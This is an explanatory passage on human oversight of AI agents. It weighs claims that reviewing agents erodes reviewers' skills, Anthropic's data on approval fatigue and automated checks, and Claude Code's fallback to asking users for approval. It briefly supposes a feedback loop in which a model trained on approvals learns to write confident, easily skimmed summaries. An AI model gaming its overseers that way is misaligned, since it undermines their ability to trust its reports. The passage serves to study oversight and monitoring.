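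Mitchell and colleagues add that the system may get worse too. If a company trains the model to treat approvals as signs of success, a tired overseer's approvals could teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a potential feedback loop and offer no evidence that it has happened.

Their evidence that skills decline comes mainly from people who used AI to help with a task. They cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Neither study looked at people checking an agent's work, and brain connectivity is a poor measure of whether someone can still write or criticise an essay. It is plausible that people lose skills they stop using, but the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" has much less support. Anthropic's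 testers got worse within a single session, which looks more like tiredness that a break can cure.

Whether supervision erodes skill probably depends on what the overseer does. An official who clicks through 200 approvals a day gets no practice in planning releases. If she takes one order at random, works out a schedule herself and then compares it with the AI's plan and log, she both practises her job and checks the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several such measures, including regular work without AI and recording one's own view before seeing the agent's.

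Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its study, to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention. This would be the most direct way to check, since an approval rate can't show it. If the official missed several, the ministry could give her a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Reviewers might also get good at recognising planted errors without getting any better at finding real ones.

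Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the answer, but argue that explanations can be wrong or sway the reader, and that no interface will cure exhaustion after a long session. Anthropic's figures still support letting an automated check handle routine approvals, since it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. After a long period of approving nothing, the user then has the difficult task of judging an agent that keeps attempting actions the check classifies as risky. An official who had left routine orders to an automated check would face the same difficulty during a flood. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

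Working through one complete order a week would give her some protection. She would cover about 50 a year, far too few to find rare faults, but she would still know how to read a log when an investigation depended on it.
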